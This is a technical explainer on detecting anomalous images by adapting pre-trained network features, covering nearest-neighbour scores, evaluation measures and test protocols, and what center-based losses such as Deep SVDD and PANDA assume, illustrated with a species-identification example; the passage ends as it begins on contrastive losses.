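# Detecting unfamiliar images with adapted pre-trained features, and what one-class fine-tuning assumes

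## How can a network recognise an unfamiliar image when it has seen only normal ones?

Anomaly detection in images means deciding whether a new image belongs with a given collection of images. The images in the collection are the normal data, which a detector trains on and should accept, whatever they show. An anomaly, also called an outlier or a novelty, is a test image from outside the distribution of the normal data. Anomaly detection in general is used to catch fraud, network intrusions and failing machinery, as Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen note in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (2020). The most interesting anomalies, such as the signs of a new disease, are often ones that nobody has yet recorded. An ordinary classifier needs examples of both normal and anomalous images, but in this task only normal ones are available.

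A common approach is to take a neural network already trained on a large general dataset, fine-tune it (continue its training) on the normal images, and flag any new image that the network places far from them. Because the fine-tuning data includes no anomalies, the method depends on an assumption about the normal images or about what anomalies will look like. This assumption is usually unstated, and when it is false, fine-tuning can make the detector worse than one that uses the original network.

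### A service that identifies species

Suppose a service identifies species by using a collection of photographs of the species it covers. When a user sends a new photograph of one of these species, the service should accept it and name the species. When the species is not in the collection, the service should flag the photograph and pass it to an expert. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, drew this example from iNaturalist, a platform where the public uploads pictures of living things. They also gave the examples of diagnostic software that encounters an unknown disease and a self-driving car that encounters an unknown kind of vehicle.

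Such records commonly have gaps. According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, a species needs at least 100 photographs and 60 observations to enter the platform's image model, so a named species with dozens of sightings can still be missing. The model covered about 100,000 taxa (species or broader groups) by April 2025, according to users of the iNaturalist forum, and an update in May 2026 added over 1,300 more. The Earth has perhaps 10 million species, according to CBS News' *How iNaturalist app users have fun while aiding science*. In the same article, the platform's director, Scott Loarie, says that users' sightings lead to the description of a new species almost every month.

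In Montana, a state programme has experts verify the app's algorithmic identifications. Over 30 species have been found there for the first time this way, most of them invasive, according to Montana Public Radio's *How phone-toting citizen-scientists help stop the spread of invasive species* (2026). A species can be new to Montana but familiar to the model, so whether it counts as normal depends on whose records are used.

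A standard classifier handles these cases poorly because it can only assign labels from a fixed list. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) describes several current wildlife classifiers as closed-world in this sense, including SpeciesNet, which was trained on more than 60 million images of about 2,000 species. The problem is worse for insects because a vast number of species have not been described, as *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for species discovery, points out.

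The detector also has to ignore differences that do not matter. A fox looks very different in night-time infrared than in daylight, but the service should accept both pictures. Ahmed and Courville therefore restrict the task to semantic differences, meaning differences in the content a person would label, and they add that the context decides which content counts. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises furniture should treat it as an ordinary picture of a bed. In the species service, the semantic class is the species, and the detector should ignore differences in camera, lighting and background.

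### What the detector knows about the normal images

Researchers have studied several versions of this task under overlapping names, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) covers them together. The versions that matter for fine-tuning differ in whether the normal images span many semantic classes and whether anyone has labelled those classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels*, Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen (2021) divide the field by these properties.

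| Setting | Semantic classes in the normal data | Class labels | In the species service |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class classification, narrow form | One | None | Records of a single beetle species |
| Out-of-distribution detection with labels | Many | One per image | Records sorted by species |
| Many classes without labels | Many, number unknown | None | A large unsorted archive |

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. When the training data has labels, OOD detection usually accompanies a classifier, and Cohen and colleagues describe two ways the labels help. First, a classifier trained on them gives a confidence for each new image, and low confidence suggests that the image is out of distribution. Second, training with labels shapes the features. A network trained to tell animal species apart becomes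 more sensitive to skin texture and head shape and less sensitive to viewing angle and light.

An unsorted archive comes with neither kind of help, though its images are just as varied. Cohen and colleagues observed that this case had received little attention, since most work either used labels or tested on a single class. This case is probably the most common in practice. *CA2* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites repositories of naturalists' photographs and surveillance video as examples of normal data with an unknown number of classes. In surveillance video, normal behaviour may be of one kind or many, depending on the camera's position and the area it covers.

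The "one" in "one-class classification" refers to the single label "normal" that all training images share. Zhang and colleagues use the term in a wide sense that covers both unlabelled rows of the table. In both, the detector learns to accept normal data and reject everything else from unlabelled normal examples only, whether they belong to one species or many.

All of these settings assume that the training images contain no anomalies, which is rarely true of real archives. As a simple fix, Bergman and colleagues measure how far each training image lies from the others, discard the most isolated ones, and treat the rest as normal. In practice they discard half the collection, which they can do because their detector needs few images.

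### From photograph to feature vector

A digital photograph is a long list of pixel values, and the distance between two lists is a poor measure of how similar the photographs look. If a beetle moves slightly to the left between two shots, many pixel values change even though the content stays the same. Bergman and colleagues found that comparing raw images in this way does not work well.

A trained network supplies a more useful list of numbers, called the image's feature vector. An image classifier computes a series of intermediate results on the way from an image to a class label, and the feature vector is the last of these before the label. It contains several hundred or a few thousand numbers. Feature vectors from a network trained on a large general dataset are called pre-trained features. Much of the work on anomaly detection takes them from a ResNet, a widely used type of image network,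 trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Because the network had to separate many categories during training, images with similar content tend to have feature vectors that are close together. This also holds, though less strongly, for categories that were not in ImageNet.

One could instead train a network from scratch on the normal images. But Reiss, Cohen and colleagues argue in *PANDA* (2020) that normal datasets are often small, which limits the features a network can learn from them. Zhang and colleagues add, citing earlier work, that training from scratch without labels on some of the usual substitute tasks produces low-level features that generalise poorly to unfamiliar content.

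Reiss and colleagues describe detectors of this kind as a sequence of three stages:

1. Obtain an initial feature extractor $f_0$, typically by downloading a pre-trained network.
2. Adapt it to the normal images by fine-tuning, which gives a new extractor $f$. This stage is optional.
3. Compute the features of the normal images and score each new image by how sparsely the normal features lie around it.

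The second stage is called feature adaptation. A detector that skips it uses frozen features, so $f = f_0$, and has no training of its own. It runs the normal images through the network once, stores the resulting vectors, and can then score new images. This makes frozen features the natural baseline. If two detectors share a starting network and a scoring rule but only one adapts its features, any difference in their accuracy comes from the adaptation.

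### The nearest-neighbour score

The simplest scoring rule is the distance from the new image to the closest normal training image in feature space. For normal images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a new image $x$, the nearest-neighbour score is

$$s(x) = \min_{i = 1, \dots, N} \lVert f(x) - f(x_i) \rVert .$$

The double bars stand for Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which is found by subtracting the vectors, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A larger score means a more anomalous image, and the detector flags every image whose score exceeds a threshold.

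Real feature vectors are too long to draw, but two dimensions are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the records hold two photographs of beetles, with features (4, 3) and (3, 4), and two of moths, with features (−4, 3) and (−3, 4). A new photograph P has features (4, 4). Its distance to each beetle photograph is 1, and the moths are much farther away, so its score is 1. Photograph Q has features (0, 5). Its nearest neighbours are the beetle at (3, 4) and the moth at (−3, 4), both at a distance of √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16, so its score is about 3.16. With a threshold of 2, the service accepts P and sends Q to an expert.

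The calculation does not use the fact that the records contain two kinds of insect, and the formula would be the same for any number of kinds. An older approach fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to each class and measures the distance from its centre, adjusted for the spread of the class. This requires knowing the classes, and the features must follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of a trained classifier and found that they were not Gaussian.

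Relying on one neighbour is risky because if a single wasp is in the records by mistake, every later wasp may pass as normal. Many detectors therefore use $k$ neighbours. Bergman and colleagues average the squared distances to the $k$ closest, which for Q with $k = 2$ gives (10 + 10)/2 = 10. Sun and colleagues use only the distance to the $k$-th closest. Suitable values of $k$ vary a good deal with the dataset and the rule. Bergman and colleagues usually get their best results with 2, while Sun and colleagues use 50 for one dataset of 50,000 training images and 200 for another.

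The threshold has to come from normal images too. Sun and colleagues set it so that the detector accepts a high share of them, typically 95%. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) follows the same procedure, computing the $k$-th-neighbour distance for each reference image, sorting the distances in ascending order, and taking the value at the chosen position. With 1,000 reference images and a tolerated error of 5%, that is the 950th distance. This sets how often the service will refer a known species to an expert. It doesn't determine how many unknown species the detector will accept, because the calculation includes no images of them.

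### Distance, angle and unit length

Euclidean distance depends on both the direction and the length of feature vectors. Suppose a third photograph, R, has features (8, 6). Its feature vector points in the same direction as that of the beetle at (4, 3) but is twice as long. The Euclidean distance between them is 5, so R looks more anomalous than Q.

Cosine similarity compares directions only. For two vectors $u$ and $v$ it is

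$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

where $u \cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Another way to the same end is to divide every feature vector by its own length before measuring distances. All vectors then have length 1 and lie on a circle, or in more dimensions on a sphere. The beetle at (4, 3) has length 5 and moves to (0.8, 0.6).

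| New photograph | Features | Score on original features | Features at unit length | Score at unit length | Cosine similarity to nearest normal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (4, 4) | 1.00 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Q | (0, 5) | 3.16 | (0, 1) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| R | (8, 6) | 5.00 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.00 | 1.00 |

R was the most anomalous of the three and is now the least. The last two columns rank the photographs identically, and this holds in general. For vectors of unit length,

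$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\, u \cdot v = 2 - 2\cos(u, v),$$

so the distance grows exactly when the similarity falls. It makes no difference to the ranking whether a detector scales its features and uses Euclidean distance, as that of Sun and colleagues does, or adds up one minus the cosine similarity over the nearest normal images, the rule that Reiss and Hoshen (2021) adopt in *Mean-Shifted Contrastive Loss for Anomaly Detection*.

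Scaling discards the length of each vector. If R really were an unrecorded species and its vector differed from normal ones only in length, the scaled detector would miss it. Scaling helps when length has little to do with whether an image is normal, and Sun and colleagues count it among the key reasons their method works.

### Two measures of a detector

To compare detectors, researchers score a set of test images whose status they know and summarise how well the scores separate the two groups. Take ten test photographs, six of recorded species and four of unrecorded ones, with these invented scores:

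| Photographs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Normal (recorded species) | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.60 |
| Anomalies (unrecorded species) | 0.35, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 |

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image. Random scoring gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Six normal images and four anomalies make 24 pairs. The anomalies at 0.70 and 0.90 score higher than all six normal images, and those at 0.35 and 0.50 each score higher than five, all but the one at 0.60. The AUROC is therefore 22/24, or about 92%.

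FPR95 is the share of anomalies that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold accepts 95% of normal images. A lower value is better. Accepting five of the six normal images would fall short of 95%, so the threshold has to rise to 0.60 to accept the sixth. The detector then also accepts the anomalies at 0.35 and 0.50, so FPR95 is 2/4, or 50%. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which can mislead because "positive" here means normal, so a false positive is an anomaly that the detector accepted.

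The same ten scores give an AUROC that looks good and an FPR95 that looks bad, and neither is perfect because one normal image scored 0.60. If that image had scored 0.32, the AUROC would be 100% and the FPR95 zero. A few normal images that resemble nothing else in the records can raise FPR95 sharply. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that no service would choose.

Neither measure depends on how rare anomalies are, and Ahmed and Courville object to AUROC for this reason. Suppose a service receives 10,000 photographs, of which 10 show unrecorded species, and its detector flags 90% of anomalies and 5% of normal images. The experts receive 9 discoveries and about 500 false alarms. If half the photographs showed unrecorded species, the same detector would send them 4,500 discoveries and 250 false alarms, with the same AUROC. Ahmed and Courville prefer average precision,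 which reflects the share of flagged images that are anomalies. Most work on adapting pre-trained features still uses AUROC.

### Three ways to build a test

Labelled photographs of true anomalies are scarce almost by definition, so researchers build test sets from ordinary classification datasets. They do this in three main ways, and the choice affects which methods score well.

Researchers most often test one-class methods by treating one class of a dataset as normal and all the others as anomalous. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, has 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class. If "bird" is the normal class, the detector trains on 5,000 birds and then has to separate 1,000 new birds from 9,000 images of other classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Researchers repeat this with each class as the normal one, which gives $C$ tests for a dataset with $C$ classes,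 and report the average.

This protocol tests methods with only one normal class. A method that works only when all normal images belong together will do well on it, and the result won't show that limitation. Ahmed and Courville advise against the protocol for a different reason. People who model a single class in practice are usually looking for subtle variations of the same object, and telling birds from trucks is a much coarser task. Datasets also differ in how broad a single class is. Zhang and colleagues point out that the birds of CIFAR-10 include different breeds, so a detector trained on them has been trained on more variety than one trained on a single breed.

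The reverse arrangement holds out each class in turn as the anomaly and treats all the others as normal. Ahmed and Courville recommend it as the default for object recognition. It resembles the situation of the species service, whose records cover many species but not the one that has just arrived. Normal images and anomalies come from the same dataset, so a detector gains little from quirks in how the pictures were collected. For finer distinctions, Ahmed and Courville assembled groups of related ImageNet classes, including spiders, fungi and colubrid snakes, in which the held-out class closely resembles the rest. Their own experiments use class labels for the normal images, but the protocol works equally well without them.

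A third protocol takes one whole dataset as normal and another as anomalous. For example, CIFAR-10 may be the normal data, with photographs of house numbers or scenes as the anomalies. This is the standard design in OOD detection with labels, and Cohen and colleagues use it without labels. It allows many normal classes, but two datasets differ in more than their content. Some early tests used scene photographs with artefacts from careless shrinking, which a detector could pick up regardless of what the pictures showed. A test of the species service could have the same problem. iNaturalist warns its users that its model probably handles pinned insects badly, since it has learned from photographs of live ones in the wild. If field photographs were normal and a museum's pinned specimens were anomalies, a detector might score very well by detecting little besides the pins. The two datasets can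 also overlap in content. Ahmed and Courville note that one popular "anomalous" dataset contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, all of which are classes in CIFAR-10.

Pre-trained networks complicate all three designs. If the anomalies belong to categories in ImageNet, a network trained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise them from labelled images, and they are new only to the last stage of the detector. Cohen and colleagues leave ImageNet pictures out of their CIFAR-10 tests for this reason. Zhang and colleagues go further and draw the anomalies for their many-class tests from 64 classes absent from the standard ImageNet training set.

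A few tests come closer to the conditions of a working service. *Plant identification in an open-world (LifeCLEF 2016)* (2025) reports on a 2016 challenge in which the organisers supplied training images for 1,000 species. They warned participants that a large fraction of the test images would belong to none of these species, and that some might not show plants at all.

### Four ways to adapt the features

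Zhang and colleagues sort the methods for adapting pre-trained features to unlabelled normal data into four families, each with its own assumption. Center-based methods pull the features of all normal images toward one fixed point, as though the images belonged to a single class. Contrastive methods pull the features of two altered copies of the same image together and push those of different images apart, which suits normal data with many classes. Outlier exposure trains the network to separate the normal images from a stand-in set of outliers, on the assumption that real anomalies will resemble the stand-ins. Pseudo-label methods cluster the normal images and then train the network to predict each image's cluster, which requires choosing in advance a number of clusters reasonably close to the true number of classes.

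## What does pulling all normal images toward one center assume?

Center-based adaptation grew out of a method that left the features alone. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, looked for the smallest sphere that encloses most of the normal data. Their method, known as SVDD, takes the feature vectors as given and chooses a center $c$ and a radius $R$ by solving

$$\min_{R,\,c,\,\xi}\; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert f(x_i) - c \rVert^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

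Here $\xi_i$ measures how far image $i$ lies outside the sphere, and $\nu$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for leaving images outside. A small $\nu$ makes the penalty large, so the sphere grows until it holds nearly all the images. A new image that falls outside the sphere counts as an anomaly.

A single sphere can fit data with several classes because SVDD usually works through a kernel, a similarity function that implicitly places the data in a much higher-dimensional space. As Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep One-Class Classification*, SVDD with the common Gaussian kernel and enough data finds the region where the data is denser than some level. If the data forms two clumps, such as beetles and moths, that region can have two separate pieces, so one sphere in the kernel's space can represent both without including everything in between. The practical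 drawbacks are that the computation grows at least with the square of the number of images and that someone has to supply good features.

Ruff and colleagues dropped the kernel and trained a neural network to produce the features. Their method, Deep SVDD, also reverses the fitting. SVDD moves a sphere to fit the features, while Deep SVDD fixes the center and moves the features toward it. The simpler of its two versions minimises

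$$L_{\text{center}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f(x_i) - c \rVert^2$$

plus a small penalty on large network weights. This is the center loss. For $c$, Ruff and colleagues use the average of the features that the network produces before this training begins. They score a new image by its squared distance to $c$, so the finished detector doesn't need to store any normal images.

Ruff and colleagues reasoned that a network can bring all the normal images close to one point only by picking out what those images have in common. An image without those common features should then land farther away. This reasoning holds only if the normal images share something that anomalies lack, and they described the loss as assuming that most of the training data comes from one class. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) interprets the method as a form of clustering with one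 cluster, represented by a single prototype.

### The trivial optimum

The center loss is an average of squares, so it can't fall below zero, and it equals zero exactly when $f(x_i) = c$ for every training image. A network can achieve this with an output that doesn't depend on its input. If its last layer computes $Wz + b$, where $z$ is the previous layer's output, then setting $W = 0$ and $b = c$ makes the output $c$ for every image, whether it shows a beetle, a moth or a truck. Every anomaly score is then zero, and the AUROC is 50%. More normal images would not help, because the constant output fits them equally well. A classifier avoids this because it has to give different outputs for images with different labels.

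Ruff and colleagues proved that a constant solution of this kind exists for any network with bias terms, such as $b$ above, and removed these terms from their network. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposed penalties that make removing them unnecessary. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse first among Deep SVDD's deficiencies.

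Perera and Patel (2018), in *Learning Deep Features for One-Class Classification*, met the same problem when they started from a pre-trained network. They measured the compactness of the normal features by their variance within each training batch. When they trained only to reduce this variance, the learned filter weights and the output for every image went to zero. *One-Class Classification* (2021) describes the simplified Deep SVDD loss in much the same way, as lowering the variance within the normal class.

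Their solution was joint training. At each step the network receives one batch of normal images and one batch of labelled ImageNet photographs, and it minimises

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{compactness}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1 .$$

Joint training penalises a constant output, because a network that produced one could not classify the ImageNet photographs. Perera and Patel also froze all but the last four layers. They tested the method on photographs of six kinds of object, including chairs and boats, with strange-looking examples of the same objects as the anomalies. With nearest-neighbour scoring, joint training raised the AUROC from 79.0% to 93.0% for AlexNet, an early image network, and from 84.7% to 95.6% for the larger VGG16.

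Reiss and colleagues objected that joint training requires keeping about 50,000 ImageNet images, and that the second task may limit learning on the first. Their method, PANDA, drops the second task. It takes a ResNet trained on ImageNet, sets $c$ to the average frozen feature of the normal images, and trains the last two of the network's four blocks on the center loss. In the main variant, a penalty on changes to the weights that mattered most for ImageNet delays the collapse. After training, PANDA scores images by their distance to the nearest normal images, not to $c$.

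### When the pull helps

Moving features toward the center improves a detector only if the distances of normal images shrink proportionally more than those of anomalies. If a network shrank every distance tenfold, the center loss would fall by 99%, but the ranking of images, and therefore the AUROC, would not change.

Pulling normal images toward one center can improve detection when those images vary in ways that have nothing to do with being normal. Suppose the records hold one species of beetle. The first entry of each feature vector depends on the viewing angle, the second depends on body shape, and the center is (0, 0). A beetle of the recorded species seen from an odd angle has features (6, 0), and a beetle of an unrecorded species has features (0, 3). The detector wrongly ranks the first beetle as more unusual because it is farther from the center. If most of the center loss comes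 from differences in viewing angle, training will mainly shrink the first entry. If that entry shrinks tenfold, the first beetle is 0.6 from the center while the second is still 3 away, so the ranking is correct. Nearest-neighbour scoring benefits in the same way if few photographs in the records share the odd angle.

Reiss and colleagues observed something like this while training on one class of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures like CIFAR-10 but with more categories. Normal and anomalous test images all moved closer to the center. But when the researchers divided each distance by the average for the training images, the result stayed the same for normal images, while for anomalies it first rose and then fell, and the AUROC rose and fell with it.

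### Two classes and one center

If the normal data contains several classes, the center loss splits into two parts. Let class $k$ make up a share $p_k$ of the normal images and have the average feature $\mu_k$. Then

$$L_{\text{center}} = \underbrace{\sum_k p_k\, \mathbb{E}_k \lVert f(x) - \mu_k \rVert^2}_{\text{within classes}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p_k \lVert \mu_k - c \rVert^2}_{\text{between classes}},$$

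where $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the average over the images of class $k$. To derive this, write $f(x) - c$ as $(f(x) - \mu_k) + (\mu_k - c)$ and expand the square. The cross term averages to zero within each class because $\mu_k$ is the class average. The first part is the spread of the images around their own class average. The second is the spread of the class averages around the center, and when $c$ is the overall average, as at the start of training, this is the between-class variance.

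Training lowers the sum regardless of which part shrinks. Reducing the first part makes each species more compact, which the detector needs, but reducing the second makes different species overlap.

Suppose the records hold equal numbers of beetles and moths, and the two class averages lie on opposite sides of the center, each 10 units away. Within each class, the mean squared distance from the class average is 1. The loss is 1 + 10² = 101, of which 100 comes from the gap between the classes. Making both classes perfectly compact would reduce the loss by only 1. Shrinking the gap tenfold without changing the spread within each class would reduce it to 1 + 1² = 2.

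We now add a photograph of an unrecorded species, which lies midway between the classes at (0, 0) and stays there during training. To calculate its scores, we place the normal training images at (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), which gives the spreads above. We also place a new photograph of a recorded beetle at (11, 0). After the gap shrinks, the training images lie at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the new beetle photograph lies at (2, 0).

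| Scoring rule | Stage | New photograph of a recorded beetle | Unrecorded species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to center | Before | 11.00 | 0.00 |
| Distance to center | After | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Distance to nearest normal image | Before | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| Distance to nearest normal image | After | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Under distance-to-center scoring, the unrecorded species gets the lowest possible score both before and after training. The detector fails even before training because the middle of the sphere contains no normal images. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) makes a similar criticism of Deep SVDD, whose loss keeps features close to the center but doesn't make them fill the sphere, so much of it can be empty.

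Under nearest-neighbour scoring, the frozen features separate the two photographs easily, and training destroys that separation. The loss has fallen by 98%, so the run would look like a success from the training record alone. The network has not fully collapsed, since its output is still far from constant. Reiss and colleagues treat full collapse as the extreme case of a broader problem, in which features lose useful distinctions during training.

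The example is built to show the effect at its strongest. If the class averages had started 1 unit from the center instead of 10, the gap would have accounted for only half the loss. An anomaly that differs from the normal images in some other direction would also be easier to detect. One at (0, 8) starts about 12.2 units from the nearest normal image and ends about 7.1 away, still well beyond the recorded beetle's 1.41. The loss also doesn't constrain where images outside the training data go, so an anomaly midway between the classes may not stay there. The training makes anomalies harder to detect when they resemble a mixture of the normal classes. A species service would probably see many of these, because an unrecorded insect often shares some features with one recorded species and some with another.

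### Results with one normal class

Most published tests of these methods use a single normal class, which avoids the problem. In 2018 Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, using each of the ten classes in turn as the normal one. Deep SVDD averaged 94.8% on the digits, and the older kernel SVDD, which used compressed pixel data, averaged 91.3%. Both averaged 64.8% on CIFAR-10, where Deep SVDD scored 50.8%, close to chance, with birds as the normal class. Ruff and colleagues gave the kernel method a small advantage by tuning it on a tenth of the test images. Deep SVDD learned its initial features from the normal images alone, by compressing and reconstructing them.

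Starting from ImageNet features made a much larger difference than the center loss. The following table gives the average AUROC, in percent, from Reiss and colleagues' published comparisons. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and DIOR contains objects cut out of aerial photographs.

| Dataset | Deep SVDD | Frozen ImageNet features | Joint training | PANDA, main variant | PANDA's gain over frozen |
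|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 96.2 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | 67.0 | 94.1 | 91.1 | 94.1 | 0.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.8 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 95.6 | 1.1 |
| Cats vs Dogs | 50.5 | 96.0 | 96.1 | 97.3 | 1.3 |
| DIOR | 70.0 | 93.0 | 93.1 | 94.3 | 1.3 |

Joint training gained less than a point on four datasets and lost three points on CIFAR-100. Perera and Patel reported gains of 11 to 14 points, but they started from weaker features, which left more room for improvement. PANDA did better than joint training on every dataset, and on CIFAR-10 it removed about half of the remaining error.

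On CIFAR-100, PANDA's main variant did not improve on frozen features. One possible reason is that each of the 20 broad classes combines five narrower ones. "Aquatic mammals", for example, covers beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. The variance split applies to any grouping of the images, labelled or not, so the loss would pull dolphins toward beavers just as it pulls beetles toward moths. This can't be the whole explanation, because a variant of PANDA without the weight penalty, which stops training after a fixed number of steps, reached 94.8% on the same data. The penalty may therefore have prevented a useful change. PANDA also gained on Cats vs Dogs, even though dogs come in many breeds. In that dataset, however, the only anomalies are images of the other animal, and there is no particular reason to expect them to lie between breeds of the normal one.

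Changing the scoring rule tests the one-center idea more directly. If the adapted features of a single class formed a compact ball around $c$, distance to $c$ would be a good score. On CIFAR-10, PANDA scored 94.2% with distance to the center and 96.2% with nearest neighbours. So even with one labelled class, and after training designed to gather its images around a point, the detector did better when it used the positions of individual normal images.

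Evidence on whether adaptation helps with small datasets is mixed. Reiss and colleagues found that it helped mainly on larger datasets, and they considered MVTec, a collection of industrial products with about 240 normal images per product, too small for the center loss to do much when locating defects. Reiss and Hoshen later listed PANDA at 86.5% for detecting defective products in MVTec, the same as frozen features. But when they trained PANDA on only 200 images per CIFAR-10 class, it reached 95.4%, compared with 92.5% for frozen features using all 5,000. The number of images therefore can't be the only obstacle in MVTec, where the anomalies are small flaws, such as a bent wire, in products that otherwise look normal.

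### How much of the gain needed training?

Whitening is a simple way to change features without training a network. It measures how much the normal features vary in each direction and rescales them to vary equally in all directions. In the example of the oddly angled beetle, suppose the normal features have a standard deviation of 3 for viewing angle and 0.5 for body shape. Dividing by these values changes the recorded beetle's score from 6 to 2 and the unrecorded one's from 3 to 6, which corrects the ranking. The calculation has an exact solution and can't drift toward a constant output.

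To check what Deep SVDD's training contributed, Reiss and colleagues kept its initial features and scoring rule but replaced the center loss with whitening. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 64.6%, against 64.8% for the full method, so the center loss added almost nothing beyond what a linear rescaling could provide. The result was similar with the ResNet, where whitening the frozen features gave 94.6% and training only the last block gave 94.8%. PANDA's advantage appeared when they trained the last two blocks, but training all four brought the score back down to 94.9%.

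Rippel, Mertens and Merhof took a related approach in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features for Anomaly Detection* (2020), which, as Reiss and colleagues note, followed an early version of PANDA. They left the features frozen, fitted a single Gaussian distribution to those of the normal images in MVTec, and scored new images by Mahalanobis distance:

$$s(x) = \sqrt{(f(x) - \mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x) - \mu)} ,$$

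where $\mu$ is the average normal feature and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. This equals the distance to the center after whitening. The features can't collapse, because nothing changes them, but the score still assumes one center. With equal numbers of beetles and moths, $\mu$ would lie midway between them, and the unrecorded species at that point would again score zero.

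Scaling every feature vector to unit length is even simpler, and on CIFAR-10 it recovered most of PANDA's gain. The table combines results from Reiss and Hoshen's 2021 comparison of the options with the whitening and single-block results from the PANDA paper.

| Features on CIFAR-10, one normal class | Trains the network on normal images? | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 92.5 |
| Frozen, whitened | No | 94.6 |
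| Frozen, unit length | No | 95.8 |
| PANDA, last block only | Yes | 94.8 |
| PANDA, last two blocks | Yes | 96.2 |
| Angular center loss | Yes | 96.8 |

PANDA improved on frozen features by 3.7 points, and scaling alone gave 3.3 of them. Reiss and Hoshen explain this by the role of a feature vector's length in an ImageNet classifier. The classifier multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a score for each category, then converts the scores to probabilities. Doubling the vector's length doubles every score, which keeps the categories in the same order but makes the top one more probable. So length affects how confident the classifier is in a category, while direction determines the category. When Reiss and Hoshen plotted the lengths with CIFAR-10 birds as the normal class, those of normal and anomalous images overlapped. Euclidean distance depends on length, so every comparison had included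 this uninformative quantity.

This makes 92.5% a poor baseline for judging what training adds. A fairer comparison uses unit-length features on both sides. Reiss and Hoshen did this with the angular center loss,

$$L_{\text{ang}} = -f(x) \cdot c ,$$

in which $f(x)$ has length 1 and $c$ is the average of the unit-length frozen features. At unit length, a smaller distance to $c$ means a larger $f(x) \cdot c$, so lowering this loss is the same as lowering the ordinary center loss. It raised the AUROC from 95.8% to 96.8%. Training therefore added one point, which is still worthwhile because it removed about a quarter of the remaining error. The angular version keeps the assumption of a single center, though, and when Reiss and Hoshen used nine normal classes it did worse than the unit-length frozen features.

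The benefit also depended on the starting network. In the same 2021 work, PANDA raised the CIFAR-10 score of EfficientNet, another image classifier, from 89.3% to 95.3%, but lowered DenseNet's from 85.6% to 82.4% because DenseNet's features collapsed. With a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, PANDA scored 95.8%, compared with 95.7% for frozen features without unit-length scaling.

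## What does pushing normal images apart assume?

Contrastive methods treat every photograph as its own category, so they push two photographs apart even when both show the same species. A network that gives every image the same output does badly at this task, so the trivial optimum of the center loss is no longer a solution. But the method assumes that the differences between normal images are worth enlarging. This assumption is plausible for an archive of a thousand species, but less so for photographs of a single species.

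### The two effects of the contrastive loss

Training takes a batch of $B$ normal images and makes two randomly altered copies of each, for example by cropping, mirroring, blurring or changing the colours. Two copies of a beetle photograph might be a close-up of the head and a greyscale view of the whole body. Let $z_i$ be the feature vector of copy $i$, and let copy $j$ come from the same photograph. The contrastive loss for this pair is

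$$L_{\text{con}}(i,j) = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{m \neq i} \exp(\cos(z_i, z_m)/\tau)} ,$$

where the sum runs over the other $2B - 1$ copies in the batch, including $j$. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The fraction is close to 1 when copy $i$ is much more similar to its partner than to any other copy. Writing the logarithm of the fraction as a difference separates the two effects:

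$$L_{\text{con}}(i,j) = \underbrace{-\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau}_{\text{agreement}} + \underbrace{\log \sum_{m \neq i} \exp(\cos(z_i, z_m)/\tau)}_{\text{spread}} .$$

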